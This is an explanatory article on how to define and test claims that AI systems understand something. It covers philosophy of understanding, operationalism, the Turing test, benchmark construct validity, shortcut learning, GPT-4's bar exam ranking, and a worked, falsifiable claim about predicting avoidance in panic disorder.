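# Operational definitions of understanding for AI systems

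## What it means to understand something, and why the word needs a test

An operational definition of understanding names a procedure, such as a set of questions or an experiment, whose outcome determines whether a system understands something. Such a definition is needed because developers, doctors, teachers and critics say that artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand, or fail to understand, a language, a proof or a disease, but seldom say what observation would change their minds.

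Experts disagree about whether language models understand language. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that such disputes come less from the evidence than from different assumptions about what understanding requires. If so, more facts about the models might not have changed many answers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that today's language models understand language in the way people do. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, has said that current systems do not understand the world and are not even as smart as a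 household cat. Nguyen notes that Hinton does not seem to have explicitly defined "understanding".

### Understanding and knowing a fact

A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without any idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021), the difference is that the thing understood has parts that bear on one another. Even a small event has such parts. To understand why a coffee cup spilled, for example, a person connects the spill with the knee that jostled the table.

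Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, sets out a view that goes back at least to Aristotle, that a person moves from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it did by learning its cause. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks knowing the cause is not enough. Someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity moves the tides knows the cause, but Pritchard would expect her to keep asking questions until she sees how the pull makes the tides rise and fall.

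Several philosophers therefore tie understanding to what a person can do. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict whether and how changing one part will affect the others. Other philosophers reply that plain knowledge already involves such abilities, since a driver who knows that the light is red would also have noticed if it had been green. This disagreement matters little for designing a test, because both sides expect the mechanic to make sense of the unfamiliar engine.

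Asking people whether they understand something probably doesn't reveal much about whether they do. People often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but get it badly wrong when they try to explain it. For this reason, philosophers of science distinguish the feeling of understanding from actual understanding, and a test has to measure actual understanding.

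Understanding also comes in degrees. An apprentice and a master mechanic both understand engines, but the master understands them better. *Explicating objectual understanding*, a philosophical paper about understanding a whole subject by means of a theory, grades such understanding along three dimensions: how well the person can use the theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it. On such a view, the statement that someone understands chemistry depends on an unstated threshold, and two people may disagree about the statement only because they set different thresholds.

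### Two programs that predict how far things fall

Thresholds do not explain every disagreement. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy and cognitive science, describes two hypothetical programs that each take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time.

The program LOOK-UP contains a table of measured distances for a finite list of times (one second, two seconds and so on). Given a time, it looks up the corresponding distance. On one assessment, it gives the correct distance for 83% of the inputs.

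EQUATION uses a formula instead of a table. It computes the distance d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula gives 4.9 metres for one second and 19.6 for two, and doubling the time always quadruples the distance. But it leaves out air friction, which slows real objects and affects LOOK-UP's measurements. On the same assessment, EQUATION is right for only 76% of the inputs.

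Two scientists examine the programs. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the assessment constitutes understanding, wholly or in part, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode holds that performance is only evidence of understanding, which lies in how a program works inside. EQUATION contains the rule by which distance depends on time, whereas the table contains that rule at best implicitly, so Dr Decode ranks EQUATION higher. Neither has made a mistake about the facts. They accept both scores and could read every line of both programs together, and running the assessment again would change nothing. They differ over what the score has to do with understanding, which no score can tell them. (Chen and colleagues call Dr Benchmark's kind of view ability-based and Dr Decode's model-based.)

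A better assessment brings them closer. When asked for the distance after 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry. Someone who cares only about performance can now prefer EQUATION too, provided that performance includes new cases. Still, an engineer could add 2.5 seconds and any other finite list of times to the table, and Dr Decode would be no more impressed than before. EQUATION's success also has no obvious boundary. Chen and colleagues ask whether correct predictions in a vacuum would mean that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

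Philosophers have long used look-up machinery to illustrate right answers without understanding. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, and Ned Block imagined a machine built on look-up tables. The problem also has practical stakes in medicine. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who has put a puzzling case to an AI model and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. Suppose the model scores 95% on a medical diagnosis benchmark (a standard set of test questions). A model that relies on superficial cues could score the same. So the doctor looks for the model's record on similar patients, but she can't tell which patients are similar without knowing the causes of this patient's disease, which are what she asked the model about. She needs some reason to think that whatever produced the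 earlier successes will also work here.

The same two philosophers generalise the point in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026). They argue that the word "understanding" serves as a proxy for robust competence, the ability to succeed across varied and unfamiliar situations. Passengers can't watch a pilot fly in every kind of weather before boarding, so they base their trust on signs that the pilot grasps how flying works. If this is right, a test of understanding that covers only routine cases misses most of what people use the word to convey.

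### Operational definitions and their limits

The idea of defining a concept by a procedure comes from the American physicist Percy Bridgman. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and every existing gauge broke down. This left him wondering what a statement about pressure meant when nothing could measure it. In 1927 he proposed that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Operationalism* (2009) describes his favourite example, length. A surveyor measures the length of a field with a ruler, and an astronomer calculates the distance to the moon from the time light takes to get there and back. Bridgman thought these were, strictly, two concepts, and that scientists may use one name for both only because the two procedures give the same number wherever both are possible.

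Psychologists took up the proposal eagerly. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger as time since last feeding. He needed to control hunger in his experiments, and two laboratories can agree on how long ago a rat ate even though they could never agree about what it feels. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling. An operational definition also shows where a familiar word has no settled use. Physicists called distant events simultaneous long before Einstein pointed out that they needed a procedure for deciding whether they were. He proposed checking whether light beams from the two events meet halfway between them.

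Alan Turing made the best-known operational proposal about machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is which. In the first version the players are a man and a woman; then a machine takes the man's part. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also conceded that opinions would differ about whether the game was a fair substitute for the original question.

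Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with five-minute conversations. Each participant talked with a person and a program at once and then judged which was the human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time when instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. That far exceeded Turing's forecast, but it did not end the argument over whether machines think or understand. The lower scores help to show why, since ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, passed for the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, a far more capable program, 21%. The game measures how well a program imitates a person in conversation, which is evidently different from what most people mean by understanding.

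The standard worry about operational definitions is that a concept is more than any one procedure for measuring it. We can sensibly ask whether time since last feeding measures hunger well, since a rat that got a single crumb an hour ago is probably hungrier than the elapsed time suggests. The question would make no sense if hunger were simply time since last feeding. Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that his slogan went too far when taken out of context. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that defining a separate concept for every procedure would give science endless versions of length and temperature. Later psychologists kept the method without the slogan. They treated operational definitions as provisional, fixing only part of a word's use, and checked one procedure against another.

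AI researchers have inherited the problem and call it construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles, defines it as how well a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an ability, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly, so researchers have to look at patterns across several tests. For example, scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together, and the pattern should also distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities.

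*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) provisionally defines machine understanding of a statement as five measurable abilities. The machine must be able to check the statement against the knowledge it already holds, connect the statement's terms to known things, derive consequences by traceable steps, act on the statement by running the relevant computations, and mark the limits of its coverage by refusing questions outside them. The paper does not claim that a machine with all five abilities is intelligent in any wider sense. These tests suit software that stores explicit facts and rules. A good mechanic often cannot trace a hunch back to its premises, and so might well fail the third test.

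### Neural networks, in plain terms

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks, and nobody wrote down their rules the way a programmer would write EQUATION. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and everything else. A 28-by-28-pixel picture enters as a list of 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes them on after a simple adjustment, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs a probability that the picture shows a cat. Training runs the network on examples, called training data, and changes the weights little by little to reduce its errors. Large language models have billions to trillions of weights and train on enormous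 quantities of text by predicting a missing part of it.

A good score on the training data shows very little, because a network can get one by memorising the answers. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on examples with random answers. The networks learned to reproduce the answers perfectly, which they could only have done by memorising them, since there was no pattern to find. Researchers therefore test networks on held-out data, which is kept out of training. But held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so success on them may not carry over to out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from anything in training. For example, a network that recognises ordinary photographs of a familiar object may fail when the object appears from an unusual angle.

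A system may also succeed for the wrong reason. One benchmark that Mitchell and Krakauer discuss presents a short argument and two statements, and the system must choose the statement that fits the argument. For instance, one argument is that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human performance. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice regardless of the argument. When the researchers altered the data so that these words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's performance fell to roughly chance. Such a cue is called a shortcut, and ordinary held-out items will not expose it if they contain the same cue.

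Researchers can also look inside a network, as Dr Decode would want. A network's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Some directions in that space, called features, represent a property or a thing. In one language model, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Activity along it rose when the model processed text about the bridge in different languages or images of it. When the researchers pushed the activity further in that direction, the model kept bringing up the bridge in its answers.

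Queloz and Beckmann describe a small network that researchers trained on clock-style addition, in which the count restarts after reaching a maximum. At first the network seemed only to have memorised its examples. After a researcher left it training during a vacation, its accuracy on unseen sums had risen sharply. Later analysis found a circuit (a set of network components that together carry out one procedure) that treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles. The network had changed from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION.

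### Five senses of the word

People who show one sign of understanding usually show others. A student who can explain how a pump works can usually predict what it will do and say what is wrong when it stops. Queloz and Beckmann argue that inferring one ability from another is risky with language models, because their answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, so a model may do well in one respect and badly in another. This is a good reason to define and test each sense of "understanding" separately.

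Understanding as prediction means getting new cases right. Understanding as explanation means being able to state why something happened, in terms of what the outcome depended on. Understanding an intervention means knowing what follows when somebody sets a variable from outside, as when a doctor gives patients a drug instead of observing which of them already take it. Understanding as unification means covering many cases with few principles, as Johannes Kepler did when he reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. Understanding as translation between levels of description means being able to restate an account in another vocabulary while keeping it correct, for example by describing the voltages in a chip as the arithmetic that the chip performs.

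## How to state a claim of understanding so that it can fail

Suppose a company says that its therapy chatbot understands anxiety, and a reviewer finds that the chatbot gives a frightened teenager bad advice. The company can reply that the reviewer tested last year's version, that the reviewer had switched off the chatbot's access to the patient's notes, that the claim was only about adults, or that human therapists give bad advice too. Any of these replies may be fair. But if the company can pick one after seeing the result, no result will count against the claim.

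A claim that can fail has to settle seven things before anyone runs the test:

- the system, or what exactly does the understanding;
- the target, or what the system understands;
- the sense of "understands", such as prediction or explanation;
- the scope, or the range of cases that the claim covers;
- the conditions of use, such as the tools, information and time that the system gets;
- the standard of success, or how well the system has to do and who judges it;
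- the refuting result, or the outcome that would show the claim to be false.

Chen and colleagues set out a five-step procedure that covers much of this list. An assessor first names the system and then the target, since a system can understand one part of a subject and not another. Third, she says which notion of understanding she is using, including whether it requires a particular history or conscious experience. Fourth, she compares the claim with the evidence and narrows the system or the target if the evidence does not support the whole claim. For example, if she has tested one model on English grammar, she might narrow "language models understand language" to "this model understands English grammar". Finally, she says whether the system understands the target. However, she does not have to state in advance what counts as success or what result would refute the claim, so she could follow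 every step and still end up with a claim that nothing could contradict.

### Where the system begins and ends

The question "Does GPT-4 understand logic problems?" can mean more than one thing. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people talk about AI systems and give a human counterpart for each.

A base system is a general technique or design, such as the large language model. Asking whether language models understand language is like asking whether human beings, as a species, do. A trained system is one particular product of training with its weights frozen, such as GPT-4, and is comparable to the graduates of a particular language school. An embedded system is a trained system that can draw on other resources while it runs, such as the internet or a person who prompts it to work step by step. It is comparable to graduates who have pencil and paper. A distributed system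 is a trained system and its resources counted as a single unit, and the understanding need not lie in any one part. People treat the scientific community as this kind of system when they ask whether it understands consciousness.

A claim can be about one model or about language models in general, and evidence about one level often proves little about the other. If GPT-4 fails a logic test, a later model may still pass it, so the failure does not refute the claim that a language model could pass. But a single success by any language model would refute the claim that none ever could.

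The boundary between a system and its aids is partly a matter of choice. Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, describe Bob, who is bad at explaining or recognising safe driving but has an excellent record because he follows the prompts of his car's safety system. The safety system can't drive without him. Bob alone doesn't understand safe driving the way a good unaided driver does, but Bob and the safety system together might. Zhang and colleagues also compare Alice, who keeps a physics mnemonic in her head, with David, who keeps his in a notebook. They think an assessor may count David with or without his notebook, depending on the context. That seems right, provided the assessor says which. Otherwise a developer will test a model with its tools, a critic will test it without them, and they will report on different systems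 under the same name.

Many commercial products pass each question to one of several models or modes of reasoning, so outsiders may not know which trained system answered. In that case, the claim can name the product, the date and the settings instead.

The same model can score differently under different conditions of use. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, made no significant difference. But GPT-4 scored significantly higher when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning than when it contained only the question. Anyone who claims that GPT-4 understands the law well enough to reach a certain score therefore has to specify the prompt.

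The standard of success also depends on the judge. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a "verifier" decides which questions are relevant to the target and which answers are satisfactory, and the verifier can be wrong. A person who can't tell English from French might watch a model handle French and conclude that it understands English. This kind of mistake becomes more likely as people ask models questions whose answers they can't check.

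### When a score is the understanding and when it is only evidence

Dr Benchmark's ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do, while Dr Decode's model-based account defines it by what the system has inside, such as a representation of how the parts of the thing being understood depend on one another.

Suppose a model answers 90% of 500 questions about anxiety correctly. If understanding anxiety is just the ability to answer such questions, the score directly measures how much the model understands. If understanding requires an internal representation of how anxiety works, the score is evidence that the representation exists, but weak evidence if the model could have memorised the answers. A score of 30% would refute a claim of understanding under the first definition, but under the second, a defender could reply that the model has the representation and that something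 else, such as an awkward answer format, kept it from showing in the answers.

Chen and colleagues imagine a person who regularly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, even though researchers have found information corresponding to the law in his brain. Most people would hesitate to say that he understands it. A sensible model-based claim of understanding therefore requires the internal representation to affect what the system does, so a behavioural test has some power to refute the claim.

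Researchers who make an ability-based claim from a score on those 500 questions usually mean that the model can handle questions of that kind in general, since hardly anyone cares about those particular ones. As Chen and colleagues point out, this makes the score evidence for a wider ability, even for someone who thinks that understanding is nothing more than ability. The two sides still differ in how they would test for understanding further. Dr Benchmark would try more and stranger cases, while Dr Decode would examine the program's internal workings. Both should trust the score less if the developer has optimised the model for that test. Researchers should therefore state which account of understanding they assume, and if their claim is ability-based, they should define its scope especially clearly so that readers know which wider ability the score is evidence for.

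### Two earlier sets of tests

In *Evaluating Understanding* (2017), Bieger and Thórisson proposed that a system shows understanding of a phenomenon by predicting it, achieving goals with it, explaining it and re-creating it. Their running example is a full adder, a small circuit that adds three binary digits and gives the total, from 0 to 3, as two binary digits. They build in delays, so a change in the inputs takes time to reach the outputs.

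In a prediction test, the examiner supplies the values of some variables at certain times and asks for others. The questions can run forwards, from inputs to outputs, or backwards. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a system that sees an output of 1 should infer that both inputs were 1. An output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs, and a system that understands the gate should list them all. In a goal test, the system controls two of the adder's inputs and can only watch the third. It must turn one output to 1 before a deadline while keeping another point in the circuit at 0.

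For the explanation test, imagine an AND gate with one input that has been 1 all along. The other input changes to 1, and the output follows. A good explanation picks out the input that changed and leaves the rest of the circuit alone. In the re-creation test the system might have to build an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1, out of one AND gate and three NOT gates. (The solution is to reverse both inputs, feed them to the AND gate and reverse the result.)

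Bieger and Thórisson think that a system without understanding might pass some of these tests but is unlikely to pass all four. That is plausible, but they ran no experiment to check it. They also hold a model-based account, on which a system understands a phenomenon to the extent that its internal models capture the relations among the phenomenon's parts and between the phenomenon and other things. They therefore treat test results only as evidence of whether a system understands, and they accept that it can fail for other reasons. For example, a system might have an accurate model of the adder but be unable to reason backwards or to give more than one answer. This is sensible, but it means that no single failure refutes a claim of understanding unless the examiner has ruled out such causes beforehand.

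Their scheme also sets no pass mark and does not specify how to set the scope of a claim. It uses unification only to test re-creation, by having the examiner keep asking for a shorter account, and translation between levels only to probe an explanation. In practice, an examiner also needs a good understanding of the phenomenon to write the tests, which is easy enough for an adder but much harder for a disease that nobody understands yet.

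The five tests in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (check, connect, derive, act and delimit) concern a system's grasp of a single statement. The last tests whether a system recognises where its own knowledge ends, which Bieger and Thórisson do not test separately. The paper predicts that a system whose knowledge exists only in its weights, as in a plain language model, cannot pass all five, because it has nowhere to keep explicit premises or a record of what it covers. It also states that a system with no external store of statements would refute this prediction by reliably passing all five tests at scale and correctly refusing questions beyond its knowledge. Few claims in this field come with such a condition, although "reliably" and "at scale" would need numbers before anyone could apply it.

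The five tests do little to show whether the machine is right about the world. The machine checks a statement against declared constraints and the statements it already holds as true, so it could pass with a consistent set of falsehoods. None of the tests requires the machine to predict a new observation or to cover more cases with fewer principles.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

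Once a claim has all its parts, it still needs a test that suits it. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between a background concept, a systematised concept, a measurement instrument and the resulting measurements. For anxiety, the background concept is everything people mean by the word, and the systematised concept is the definition a researcher settles on. The instrument might be a set of questions, and the measurements are the scores. Validity can fail at each step. The definition may leave out what people care about, the questions may not fit the definition, and the scores may depend on something else, such as how well the model follows formatting instructions.

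To check for these failures, researchers ask whether the questions cover every important part of the concept, which a quiz on textbook definitions of anxiety would not. They also ask whether scores predict performance outside the test. A third method is to look at patterns across several tests, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that this can mislead when applied to language models. Larger models do better on most tests, so scores on quite different tests rise together. When researchers use standard statistical methods from psychology to extract an underlying ability from the scores, they often recover little more than the size of the model.

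The review of benchmark articles in *Measuring what Matters* shows how often designers skip the earlier steps. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid. *The Benchmark Trap* probably goes too far in calling many benchmarks largely useless or misleading for lack of such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* judges GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, to be generally valid for grade-school maths, but is more doubtful about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. It also notes that models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some had seen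 the original ones in training.

A test that is valid for a modest claim can be invalid for a more ambitious one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an approach that therefore treats validity as a property of the inference drawn from a score. The researcher states the inference, lists the conditions under which it would follow, gathers evidence on whether they hold, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

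Tests that psychologists and educators designed for people need particular care, because the conditions that hold for people may not hold for models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. If the monitor shows zero, nobody concludes that the robot has died. They describe a formal condition called measurement invariance, which starts from a simple model of how a person scores on one item of a test:

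X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure, λ is how strongly the item reflects that trait, α is a baseline that shifts everyone's score on the item, and ε is random noise. The test is invariant across two groups if people or models with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Suppose an exam question requires knowing an obscure rule. Mostly people who have studied the subject deeply will know the rule, so λ is high for humans. A model that has read nearly everything may answer correctly however little it understands, which would make α high and λ close to zero for models. A correct answer would then be good evidence that a person understands the subject but almost no evidence that the model does. Researchers can look for such differences by estimating α and λ once from human answers and again from model answers.

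Sühr and colleagues also show how a study can fail to test its claim. Some researchers have given language models a personality questionnaire and concluded from human-like average scores that the models have human-like personalities. People's averages on its five-point scale lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. Such questionnaires score some items in reverse, so that an answer of 5 counts as 1. If half the items are reversed, a program that gives the same answer every time will average exactly 3, whichever answer it gives, which is within the human range. Such a study would therefore have come out much the same if the model had no personality.

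### What a bar exam score supports

A standard of success that names a percentile also has to name the comparison group, as GPT-4's result on the bar exam shows. Most American lawyers must pass this exam to get a licence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam as 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test takers. Martínez found that this ranking depended heavily on the comparison group. The 90th percentile roughly matches results from a February sitting in Illinois, where most candidates had already failed in July. He put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile against a July group and about the 62nd against first-time candidates. Among people who passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. The score of 298 stayed the same in all these comparisons, although he also questioned how the essays had been graded.

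When a person passes the bar exam, examiners infer that she understands the law well enough to practise. Even for people, the evidence for this inference is mixed. *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (Klein, 1983) compared 485 applicants' exam results with their results on a two-day test of basic legal tasks, and found that the two measured similar but not identical skills. A more recent study from Nevada, *Putting the Bar to the Test*, combined bar results with a survey of new lawyers and ratings from their supervisors, peers and judges. According to UC Law SF, whose leaders co-wrote the study, it found little correlation between exam scores and competence. The correlation may look weaker than it is because people who fail the exam don't become lawyers and so never receive such ratings.

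The inference is even less reliable for a model. Martínez observes that human candidates sit the exam without books, while a model trained on a huge amount of legal text in effect sits an open-book exam. Chen and colleagues add that GPT-4's score reflects no legal experience and may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam tests in people.

These doubts don't rule out models being very good at legal questions, and current models are far better than GPT-4. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which sixteen law professors answered 40 questions about contract law, then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI model had written them. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is strong evidence that the model can answer contract law questions to experts' satisfaction, but practising law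 involves much more. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that leading models met or beat human pass marks on Indian multiple-choice legal exams but fell short on following procedural rules, handling legal authorities with discipline and producing the kind of documents judges expect. Newer models may well have closed some of that gap, but only a test of those tasks would show it.

### "This model understands anxiety", made testable

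Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has found layers inside the system that correspond to key features of anxiety. Dr A points to its excellent benchmark scores, Dr E points to its training and its interactions with the world, and Dr P considers whether it experiences anything. They could argue indefinitely, because each has evidence for a different claim. The answer could matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether an AI psychiatrist may prescribe drugs for anxiety.

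Dr A could replace the loose claim with this one. The numbers are invented, and a real study would take them from a pilot.

| Part of the claim | What Dr A commits to |
|---|---|
| System | One named version of the model, with frozen weights, working alone |
| Target | How the fears and past attacks of people with panic disorder affect which situations they avoid |
| Sense | Prediction, on an ability-based account |
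| Scope | Adult outpatients with panic disorder whose records are in English |
| Conditions of use | A two-page clinical record, no internet or other tools, one attempt, ten minutes per patient |
| Standard of success | Picks the situation, out of four, that the patient avoids most over the next month, and is right for at least 60% of patients |
| Refuting result | Fewer than 220 correct predictions for 400 patients, or a fall of more than 10 percentage points when clinicians reword the records without changing the facts |

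Dr A chose panic disorder because "anxiety" covers everything from exam nerves to lifelong phobias, and a model might do well on one and badly on another. Each patient keeps a diary that shows which prediction was right, so nobody has to judge how wise an answer sounds. The records date from after the model's training ended, so it cannot have memorised them.

The standard has to be hard to reach without understanding. Random guessing would be right for 25% of patients. Suppose that always naming the most commonly avoided situation would be right for 40%, and that experienced therapists who read the same records are right for 60%. A model could then reach a standard of 45% by doing little more than naming that situation every time, so Dr A sets the standard at 60%, the therapists' level. She also has the records reworded in case the model relies on a shortcut, such as a phrase that clinicians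 tend to use about patients who avoid trains.

The threshold for refuting the claim is 220 correct answers rather than 240, to allow for chance. A model that is right 60% of the time in the long run would be right for an average of 240 patients out of 400, and would fall below 220 only about one time in fifty. A result from 220 to 239 neither meets the standard nor refutes the claim, so Dr A would have to test more patients.

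If the model passes, the company may say that the model predicts avoidance in these patients about as well as therapists do from the same records, but not that it knows how to treat them, which would be a claim about interventions and need a different test. Dr M may still regard the result as only evidence and ask to see what happens inside the model, and Dr E and Dr P may still think that something essential is missing. But all four can agree in advance on what would count as failure, and none of them can revise the claim after seeing the diaries.

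## Understanding as successful prediction

In this sense, a system understands a target if it gives correct answers about cases it has not seen, without relying on luck or memory. Freeborn bases his account on ruling out luck and memory, and does not require the system to explain why an answer is right. For example, an athlete who reliably catches balls thrown from new angles understands something about how balls move, even if she could not write down an equation of motion.

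Luck can produce high scores when a test accepts many answers. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move unless that column is already full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, the program predicts a legal move for more than 99% of possible positions. A tester therefore has to work out what a program that ignored the target would score before interpreting a result.

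Memorization is easy to rule out when every possible case can be listed. Freeborn ran his own version of the clock-style addition experiment with the numbers 0 to 112, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and kept a random 40% of them out of training. A network that had only memorized the training pairs could get the others right only by chance, but his eventually got nearly all of them right. Nobody can list every patient or every sentence, so testers of medical or language models can seldom be as sure. A system can also work partly from memory and partly from a rule, so the claim of understanding may hold for most of its answers but not all.

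### Forward, backward and sideways questions

For Bieger and Thórisson, a prediction is any answer that fills in missing facts about a target from given ones, whether or not it concerns the future. The missing fact can be a value, a time or even the name of a variable. A stone falling without air resistance shows how much it matters which facts are given and which are missing.

A forward question gives causes and asks for their effects. For example, how far does a stone fall from rest in two seconds, and how fast is it then moving? The answers are 19.6 metres and 19.6 metres per second. The question includes everything that influences the outcome, so each part has only one right answer.

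A backward question goes from effects to causes. For example, if a stone hits the ground at 19.6 metres per second, how high was it when it left someone's hand? If the person dropped it, the answer is 19.6 metres. But throwing it downwards at 9.8 metres per second from a height of 14.7 metres would produce the same impact speed, as would infinitely many other combinations of speed and height. As with the AND gate whose output is 0, a system that understands the target should give the range of possibilities, and a test that accepts only "19.6 metres" would mark that better answer wrong.

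Answering a sideways question means inferring one effect of a cause from another effect of the same cause. For example, the height of a drop determines both how long the stone falls and how fast it lands. If a system is told that the fall took three seconds, it can work back to the height (44.1 metres) and then forward to the landing speed (29.4 metres per second), or it can rely on having seen that three-second falls end at about that speed. Both methods work on Earth, but the second gives the wrong answer on the Moon, where gravity is weaker.

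The program EQUATION calculates how far a stone falls in a given time. It cannot calculate how long the stone takes to fall 44.1 metres, although anyone who knows algebra could get the answer from its formula. Anyone who claims that a system can predict something should therefore state which directions the claim covers. Bieger and Thórisson also advise against supplying every input and asking for every output at once, because a failure on such a test does not show which part of the target the system got wrong.

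### Changes that should make no difference

A memorised answer often depends on incidental details of the training example, so changing those details tends to spoil it. Freeborn turns this into a condition that a system has to meet if it is not merely memorising:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

Here ω is a situation, p̂(S, ω) is what system S predicts about it, and π is a change to the situation that doesn't alter the right answer. The predictions before and after the change should be about the same for every situation the claim covers and every permitted change. For example, a network that recognises cats should still recognise one when the background or lighting changes. Understanding also requires the predictions to be right, since a program that answers "ten metres" to every question meets this condition perfectly.

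Freeborn accepts that what counts as an irrelevant change depends on the tester's interests. The choice of changes can decide whether a program passes. If the tester paints the falling object red, EQUATION and the table-based program LOOK-UP both pass, because neither takes colour as an input. If the tester instead enters two seconds as 2,000 milliseconds, both fail, because LOOK-UP has no entry for 2,000 and EQUATION treats the number as seconds, returning a distance of 19,600 kilometres. An engineer could fix this with a unit converter, but Freeborn would count the converter as part of the system only if it was in place beforehand and ran automatically.

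Changing the object's weight is harder to classify. Weight doesn't affect how fast an object falls in a vacuum, so EQUATION correctly gives the same answer for a hammer and a feather. That answer is wrong in air, where the feather falls much more slowly.

The problem is worse for a target such as panic disorder. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will avoid trains, and the tester then edits her record so that she lives in a village without a station. The model now predicts that she will avoid crowded shops. Testers will count this as a failure if they think a patient's address is irrelevant, but as good sense if they think it affects what she has the opportunity to avoid. They should therefore list the permitted changes in the claim, with reasons, before they see how the model responds.

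### Inside and outside the training data

Many people hold that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly. Roughly, a system interpolates when it succeeds on new cases within the range of its training data, and extrapolates when it succeeds beyond that range. Suppose LOOK-UP could draw a straight line between neighbouring entries in its table. If the table listed falls without air resistance of 19.6 metres in two seconds and 44.1 metres in three, LOOK-UP would return about 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, close to the correct 30.6. But it could not give a distance for a fall longer than any in the table, because there would be no later entry to draw the line to. Success outside the range therefore seems to be better evidence of understanding than success within it.

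It is hard to tell where a system's training range ends, because whether a case lies outside it can depend on how the system receives the case. Freeborn describes an experiment in which Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. Marcus concluded that the network could not go beyond its training data. Treated as quantities, the odd numbers lie within the training range, since 3 is between 2 and 4. But if the network receives numbers as binary digits, they lie outside it, because every odd number ends in a 1 and no training example did.

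Balestriero and colleagues proposed a precise definition in 2021, under which a prediction counts as interpolation if the new case lies inside the convex hull of the training cases. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The team showed that in spaces of more than about 100 dimensions, a new case hardly ever lies inside the hull.

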